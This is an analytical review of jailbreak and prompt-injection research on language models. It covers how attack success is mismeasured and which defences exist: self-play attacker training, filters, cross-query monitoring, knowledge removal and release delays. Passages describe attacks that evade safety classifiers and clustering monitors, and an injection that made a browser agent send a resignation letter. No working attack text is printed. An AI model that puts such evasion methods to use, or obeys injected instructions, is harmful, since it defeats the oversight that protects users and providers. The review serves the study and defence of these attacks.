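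Overall accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. The second set had 330 replies, none of them refusals, and people counted 73 as successes. A JailbreakBench judge that gives a single overall verdict was right on 85.5% of the 330 replies, but a judge that rejected everything would have been right on 78%. The published figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge accepted about 85 replies, of which about 55 were real successes. Its total was close to the human total because the roughly 30 replies it wrongly accepted were partly offset by about 18 real successes it missed.

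*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because it included only replies that a version of the StrongREJECT evaluator had scored as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals and left many harmless replies that the evaluator had wrongly scored as harmful. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the four judges often made the same error on these replies, and taking a vote among them did not solve the problem.

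The coin-flip result therefore suggests that a second judge is a poor check on the successes a first judge has found, but it doesn't measure the error rate on an ordinary mix of replies. By the study's counts, 1,437 of the 6,642 accepted replies (22%) were harmful. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, with 78% harmful, so the figure is uncertain, but its statement that ratings became rarer as harmfulness increased supports the counts.

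### Stopping at the first apparent success

Most attack loops stop when the judge accepts a reply, so one wrong acceptance is enough to count a failed goal as a success. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of a real success, and the judge accepts every real success but also 2% of failures.

| Maximum tries per goal | Reported success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 50 | 78% | 26% |

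Only about a third of the accepted replies are real at any budget, but the gap between the reported and real success rates grows from 2 percentage points to 52 as the budget increases. Against a target that never fulfils a request, the same loop would show a 64% success rate after 50 tries. An attacker who stops early also misses real successes, since 50 tries without stopping would produce at least one real success on about 40% of goals. As in the AMIS example, these figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent.

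One remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is to collect several replies that the judge accepts for each goal. In the paper's example, the chance that at least one is a real success rises from 34% with one accepted reply to 71% with three. The study also multiplies each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that people confirm. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N makes many tries, so a judge has many chances to accept a reply wrongly. This could also explain some of its lead over TAP at 100 queries in He and colleagues' comparison.

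Judges can also distort comparisons between targets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result for one reply per goal:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the real success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts. Suppose α is 50% for two targets. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first target's replies, it will report 60%. If the rates are 76% and 16% on the second, it will report 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both targets, yet one looks 14 points safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply.

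### What a check of 100 replies can show

Recent papers often check their judge against people on a small sample. In *RedDarwin*, two annotators checked 100 replies and agreed with the judge on 95 and 96 of them. These figures and each annotator's total imply that the judge accepted a reply the annotator rejected in all five of the first annotator's disagreements and three of the second's four. The judge therefore accepted between 5% and 9% of the replies that the annotators considered failures.

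An error rate of that size has a modest effect on a test with one reply per goal, but could have a larger effect on *RedDarwin*'s ten-query test. If the errors were independent, the judge would mark at least one of ten failed replies as a success 43% to 59% of the time. The real effect is probably much smaller, because under the same judge an agent without a library reached only 25% within ten queries on Gemini-3.8-Flash, including any real successes. But more elaborate attacks may produce replies that are harder to judge, and 100 replies spread over many attacks and models are too few to show whether they do.

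Zhang and colleagues, who built MemoAttack, had three experts score 100 replies without seeing the judge's scores. For 92% of the replies, the judge was within one point of the experts' average. All the replies came from Kimi K2.5, one of three targets, so the check provides no evidence about the other two. The sample also deliberately covered the whole range of scores, which makes close agreement easier to reach because flat refusals and complete answers are easy to tell apart.

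### How much can 20 goals show?

Even with a perfect judge, a test on a few goals gives only a rough estimate of the success rate on other goals like them. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured rate p on n goals, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
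| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |

The first three rows are Kimi-Code's results in *RedDarwin* with no library, with the published attacks, and with the evolved attacks added. The intervals for 5 and 15 successes do not overlap, but the middle interval overlaps both. Overlap doesn't prove that two rates are equal, but Fisher's exact test on these totals gives a p-value of 0.19 for each step and 0.004 for the whole rise from 5 to 15.

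A paired test makes better use of the data when both methods attack the same goals. Goals that are easy for every method or hard for every method don't help to tell the methods apart, so McNemar's test uses only the goals on which one method succeeded and the other failed. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of those goals.

The totals alone limit the range of p-values that a paired test of Kimi-Code's results could give. In the case most favourable to the evolved attacks, adding them gained five goals and lost none, which gives a p-value of 0.06. In the least favourable case, adding them gained ten and lost five, which gives 0.30. Both values are above the usual 0.05 threshold. For the full library compared with none, the p-value is between 0.002 and 0.04, so it is below the threshold in every case.

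Pairing results by goal can give much stronger evidence of a difference between two attacks, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of MemoAttack with GAP. On Kimi K2.5, MemoAttack succeeded on 143 of 150 goals and GAP on 127. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.002. MemoAttack succeeded on every goal that GAP did and on 16 more, and a paired test gives a p-value of 0.00003.

Neither kind of test covers every source of variation. Zhang and colleagues randomly divided their 150 goals into three sets of 50. TAP's success rate on Kimi K2.5 varied between the sets with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, but random choice of goals should produce only about 7. Something else probably varied too, and a Wilson interval would not account for it.

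*RedDarwin* reports 50 successes out of 50 for GPT-5.6-Sol, but that result is also compatible with a real success rate of 93%, or about one failure in every 14 goals.

### Comparing like with like

Two accurate success rates may still measure different things. Slingshot succeeded in 67% of attempts on its original target, while *RedDarwin* succeeded on 80% of goals against Gemini, with up to ten queries per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch within a single published comparison, where an attack called Generation Exploitation beat GCG by 89% to 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies per request, under many sampling settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG drew only one reply. With 392 tries, even an attack with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

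When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all settings. More random settings helped mainly by giving more requests a small chance of success, which made at least one success more likely when replies were sampled repeatedly.

Like Nguyen and colleagues, they tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 replies to each, using a setting that made the replies very random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. In an earlier study with about 50 tries per request, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, an attack that draws 50 replies should at least do better than sending the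 plain request 50 times.

Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, so getting a model to answer them is little evidence that a jailbreak works. One asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Llama 2 answered 31% of the set on the first try without any jailbreak. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

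AdvBench contains near-duplicates. For example, 24 of its 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions, so a single weakness in a model can produce many successes. It has also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it, which would make attacks look weaker than they are on new requests.

A comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same number of queries. In *RedDarwin*'s ten-query test, the evolved attacks had been through extensive development, while AutoDAN-Turbo started with a library built from 50 warm-up cases. TAP kept settings designed for a search ten rounds deep, so it probably used up its ten queries in the second round. JailbreakSkill used Kimi K3 to plan but kept a 7-billion-parameter model for other work. These choices are defensible for measuring how much an attacker can do with ten queries, but they make the results weaker evidence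 about which search method is better. Untuned competitors can also exaggerate a new method's lead, as *Claudini* warns.

MemoAttack's average number of attempts, like PAIR's "twenty queries", depends on whether the average includes failed goals. On Qwen3.5, MemoAttack needed 20% fewer attempts than AutoDAN-Turbo when each method's average includes only the goals it succeeded on, and 39% fewer when each failed goal is counted as the full 80 attempts.

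### Are the answers any good?

A jailbroken model may try to help and still give wrong answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* tested whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The researchers sent jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model without refusal training, so any drop in answer quality had to come from the prompts. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce performance most.

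*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gave this loss a name and a measure:

jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy when jailbroken / accuracy without refusal training or a jailbreak).

The study made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. The study counted only replies for which the jailbreak had worked, so refusals did not affect the tax. The tax was near zero for some attacks but over 90% for PAIR and TAP, which may have changed the meaning of the questions by rewriting them.

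*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* had rated PAIR as one of the few really effective attacks. The two findings are compatible, because the StrongREJECT evaluator gives high scores to specific, convincing replies, which can still be wrong.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tax persists in stronger models. The team applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and also tested Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five tests, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy with one.

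| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 (thinking), plain | Opus 4.6 (thinking), jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 65% | 39% | 92% | 87% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP Bio) | 82% | 55% | 90% | 88% |
| Virology (VCT, text only) | 48% | 33% | 72% | 67% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 38% | 67% | 67% |
| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 58% | 40% | 97% | 73% |

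Haiku lost an average of 33% of its accuracy and Opus with thinking lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the text with a cipher, and the stronger models were better at decoding it. Opus still lost a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning questions, which require several steps of reasoning.

Guessing makes some of these losses look smaller than they are. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would still score about 25%. Haiku lost 39% of its raw accuracy, but 64% of its advantage over guessing.

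The loss may be larger on long tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out 30 biology research tasks as an agent. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average (range 2% to 76%). Part of this loss probably came from how the team adapted the jailbreaks, which had been written for single questions. But OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 caused almost no loss on cybersecurity tasks.

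Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. That is a sensible precaution, but all 28 jailbreaks they tested were templates that need no attacker model, so the study does not show whether PAIR, TAP and similar loops still make recent models much less capable. The study also used harmless questions in place of harmful ones and tested only Anthropic's models, and current safeguards block many of its jailbreaks.

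### What a credible result should report

- The number of goals and successes, with an interval, and results for each goal so that others can run paired tests.
- Whether the rate is per attempt or per goal, and how many target queries, other model calls and preparatory runs it took.
- The success rate of the plain request, sent once and sent as often as the attack's budget allows.
- The judge's false-positive and false-negative rates against human labels, for each target and each attack.
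- The attacker model behind each competing method, and how much tuning that method received.
- Accuracy on jailbroken questions with known answers, compared with the same model's accuracy without a jailbreak.

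## What can defenders do against an attacker that keeps adapting?

An attack loop needs a model that sometimes complies with harmful requests, feedback on its attempts, enough queries to use that feedback, and a useful answer. Defenders can work against each of these by training the model to comply less often, filtering individual messages, using monitoring to cut the search short, and removing knowledge from the model so there is less to extract.

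### Training against an automated attacker

A model that trains on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. In self-play, the attacker keeps learning as the defender does. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained through self-play to find prompt injections. Its training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

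Each training scenario gives GPT-Red control of one piece of outside material, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. GPT-Red earns a reward when its injection works. The defender models, which train at the same time, earn a reward for resisting the injection and completing the user's task. If they were rewarded only for resisting, they could score well by ignoring all outside material, which would make them useless as assistants. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

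OpenAI tested the finished attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of a public prompt-injection challenge, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI does not report how many attempts either made, so part of GPT-Red's lead may come from making more attempts.

After the self-play ended, OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Sol version then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This figure and the 84% can't be read as before and after, because the 84% is a share of scenarios for injections hidden in outside material, while the 0.05% is an average over attempts at direct injection.

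A success rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. How much an attacker gains by continuing to try depends on how the successes are spread. The table compares two invented cases with the same average rate.

| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario yields at 0.05% per attempt | 1% of scenarios yield at 5%, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1% |
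| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |

OpenAI's average doesn't distinguish between these two cases, although the safeguards needed would be quite different.

The 0.05% also measures resistance to GPT-Red, the attacker that GPT-5.6 trained against. The test scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but GPT-5.6 had already trained against its style of attack, so another attacker might do better. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is "below 10%", which could be far above the 0.05% average. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, which is better evidence of general improvement. OpenAI also found no loss of ordinary capability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

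None of these results concerns jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing on GPT-5.6, so training against injections evidently did not prevent them.

A developer's one lasting advantage over outside attackers is better feedback. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a forerunner of GPT-Red that attacked the company's browser agent. Before committing to an injection, the attacker could try it in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. One injection it found made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI still expects that prompt injection, like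 scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to jailbreaks by training one model to play both attacker and defender. Its attacks were 21.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which tended to settle on a few patterns. The model was also 65.5% more robust on WildJailBreak, a jailbreak benchmark, than one trained against fixed attacks.

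The method comes with a theoretical guarantee. A reward model gives each prompt x and reply y a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. A plain refusal scores 0. Suppose the two reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The defender must then average at least 0, because otherwise it could switch to refusing everything. The attacker can't have any prompt that would push the score below that average, because otherwise it would use it. For every possible prompt x, therefore,

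r(x, y) ≥ 0,

which Liu and colleagues interpret as a safe reply.

The proof is sound, but it holds only under two conditions that are hard to meet. Training must reach the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues concede may be difficult, and the reward model must correctly identify which replies are safe. A defender at equilibrium could still give harmful answers that the reward model wrongly approves, and judges make many such mistakes.

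### Filtering prompts and replies

A filter can stop a harmful exchange even when the model's training has failed. Tan and colleagues tested several on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using their own attack, JSB, and three competitors. The simplest filter blocks text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

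Gibberish such as a GCG suffix usually has a high perplexity. Tan and colleagues set the perplexity limit at the highest value among the original AdvBench requests, so that none of those requests would exceed it. They also tested Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier from Meta, first on the prompts and then on the replies. The table shows the attack success rate that remained.

| Attack | No filter | Perplexity | Llama Guard on prompts | Llama Guard on replies |
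|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% | 57% | 32% | 24% |
| TAP | 76% | 76% | 33% | 23% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| JSB | 86% | 86% | 47% | 28% |

The perplexity filter stopped none of the four attacks, because they all use a language model to write fluent prompts. Llama Guard did better when checking replies than when checking prompts for three of the four attacks. That is plausible, since an attacker can disguise a request in many ways but needs a reply that contains the harmful content.

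These figures could be too high or too low for a real service. The filters checked only the final prompt or reply from each attack. If they checked every message, as they would in a real service, they would withhold some replies from the attacker but also reveal what gets blocked. Tan and colleagues don't report how often Llama Guard or their own Jev-based filter, which held every attack to 4% or less, wrongly flags ordinary messages. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless messages would block about 10,000 of them to catch at most 100 harmful ones.

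Filters that judge each message separately are also vulnerable to repetition, because they don't track a user's earlier attempts. The reply filter cut JSB's success rate from 86% to 28%, so about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still got through. If the chances were independent, an attacker who made five such attacks would have an 86% chance of getting at least one past the filter.

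### Monitoring across queries

An attack loop leaves a trail of similar requests, many of them refused or flagged. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's automated attack on the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack used only whether each query was flagged, so hiding the classifiers' scores would not have stopped it. But it took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The Institute's accounts for the OpenAI test were exempt from bans, but Davies and colleagues expect that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned.

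An attacker can replace banned accounts, though this takes effort and money. If the system flags a third of 660,000 queries and bans an account after 50 flags, the search would use up 4,400 accounts. The queries themselves cost about $330, so replacing accounts could become the main expense.

A provider can also look for related queries across all its users. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a monitor that works in four steps:

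1. A classifier checks each query separately.
2. The monitor converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the most similar existing group. If no group is similar enough, it starts a new one.
3. When a group reaches five queries, a second language model reads a sample of them and decides whether together they look like an attack.
4. If they do, the monitor blocks every later query that falls into the group.

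On 35 HarmBench requests, chosen because they were hard for the Institute's method, this cut the method's success rate from 77% to 0% and PAIR's from 80% to 9%. The study did not check replies, so success means only that the defence let through a message containing the harmful request. The monitor works by removing feedback. Once it blocks a group, every new attempt gets the same result, so the attacker cannot tell which version is better.

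Those attacks took no account of the monitor. When the team adapted them to it, success rates reached up to 100%. Sabolić and colleagues still consider this kind of monitoring promising and treat its weaknesses as open problems. Monitoring can also affect ordinary users, because blocking a group of messages also blocks any innocent ones that fall into it. The tests of attack success included no ordinary traffic, while a popular service may receive thousands of similar innocent questions.

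Defenders may also detect an attack too late. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a related problem, in which companies train rival models on a provider's outputs. According to the paper, existing monitoring of groups of queries probably detects these campaigns only afterwards, partly because the people behind them use many accounts in different places. A late ban can still interrupt a cyberattack that needs hundreds of steps, but it can't take back an answer the attacker already has.

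Monitoring is weakest against attacks that need few queries. RedDarwin never needed more than four queries for any request on GPT-5.6-Sol, and Sabolić and colleagues' monitor reviews a group only once it contains five. An attacker who used the same program on many similar requests might still produce a group large enough to be reviewed. OpenAI could in principle have noticed the preparation much more easily, because testing all 72 candidate programs once took at least 3,600 attempts on GPT-5.6-Luna.

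Attackers can avoid that exposure by developing attacks on open models on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them. The attacks must then transfer to the target model, and neither Slingshot's attacks nor RedDarwin's evolved attacks did so reliably. Monitoring that drives attackers to open models therefore makes their attacks less reliable, even if it never catches the attackers.

### Removing knowledge

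Once people have downloaded a model's published weights, its developer has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains. UK and US government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not block work on cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

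For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. In principle this is a stronger defence than refusal, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

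| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. General programming ability probably explains much of this, since finding a flaw in software takes many of the same skills as fixing one. Removal may work better in fields where the danger depends on specific facts, but this test provides no evidence on that.

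Moonshot's narrower aim was to avoid releasing open weights that extend what models can do in cyberattacks. It met that aim, since the released version scored lower than DeepSeek's open model, which the uncut version would have outscored.

### Should researchers publish their attacks?

Defenders can't test against attacks they don't know about. Davies and colleagues warn that weak attack algorithms may miss a system's vulnerabilities and give its developers false confidence. Publishing attack methods also helps people outside the large companies. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it, but smaller developers can't use it either, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the 84% figure.

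The objection to publishing attack code is that it also helps offenders. Researchers who build attacks often concede this. Tan and colleagues, for example, acknowledge in their ethics statement that releasing attack prompts or implementations may facilitate misuse. Researchers vary widely in how much they publish. Liu and colleagues published the code for their self-play training, and Panfilov and colleagues published Claudini's optimisers. Davies and colleagues published their core algorithm but withheld some improvements to its efficiency and stability, the jailbreak text that people had written for it, and further techniques for getting detailed answers.

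How much defenders gain by withholding attack code depends on what currently holds attackers back. Davies and colleagues point out that their attack took months of research, and that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people, who would struggle to implement it. Working code helps such people far more than a description does, but that gap is shrinking because systems such as AutoRedTeamer can already turn a published description into a working program. Withholding code while describing every detail may therefore gain less time than it once did, and withholding the details may matter more.

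Publishing a finished prompt or program carries a particular risk because attackers can use it without running a search that might expose them to monitoring. Someone who has only the algorithm must still run that search. This is a reason to give developers time to block specific attacks before anyone publishes them, even if the general method is published immediately.

### Delaying release

A developer can also delay a model's release until its defences are better. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the essay's announcement that Anthropic has paused the general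 release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

Anthropic's classifiers are among the strongest published defences, yet the company evidently does not expect safeguards that were adequate for one model to be adequate for a more capable one.

The pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. That delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause in releases faces the same commercial pressure, and while it lasts, attackers can still use existing models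 from Anthropic and its competitors.
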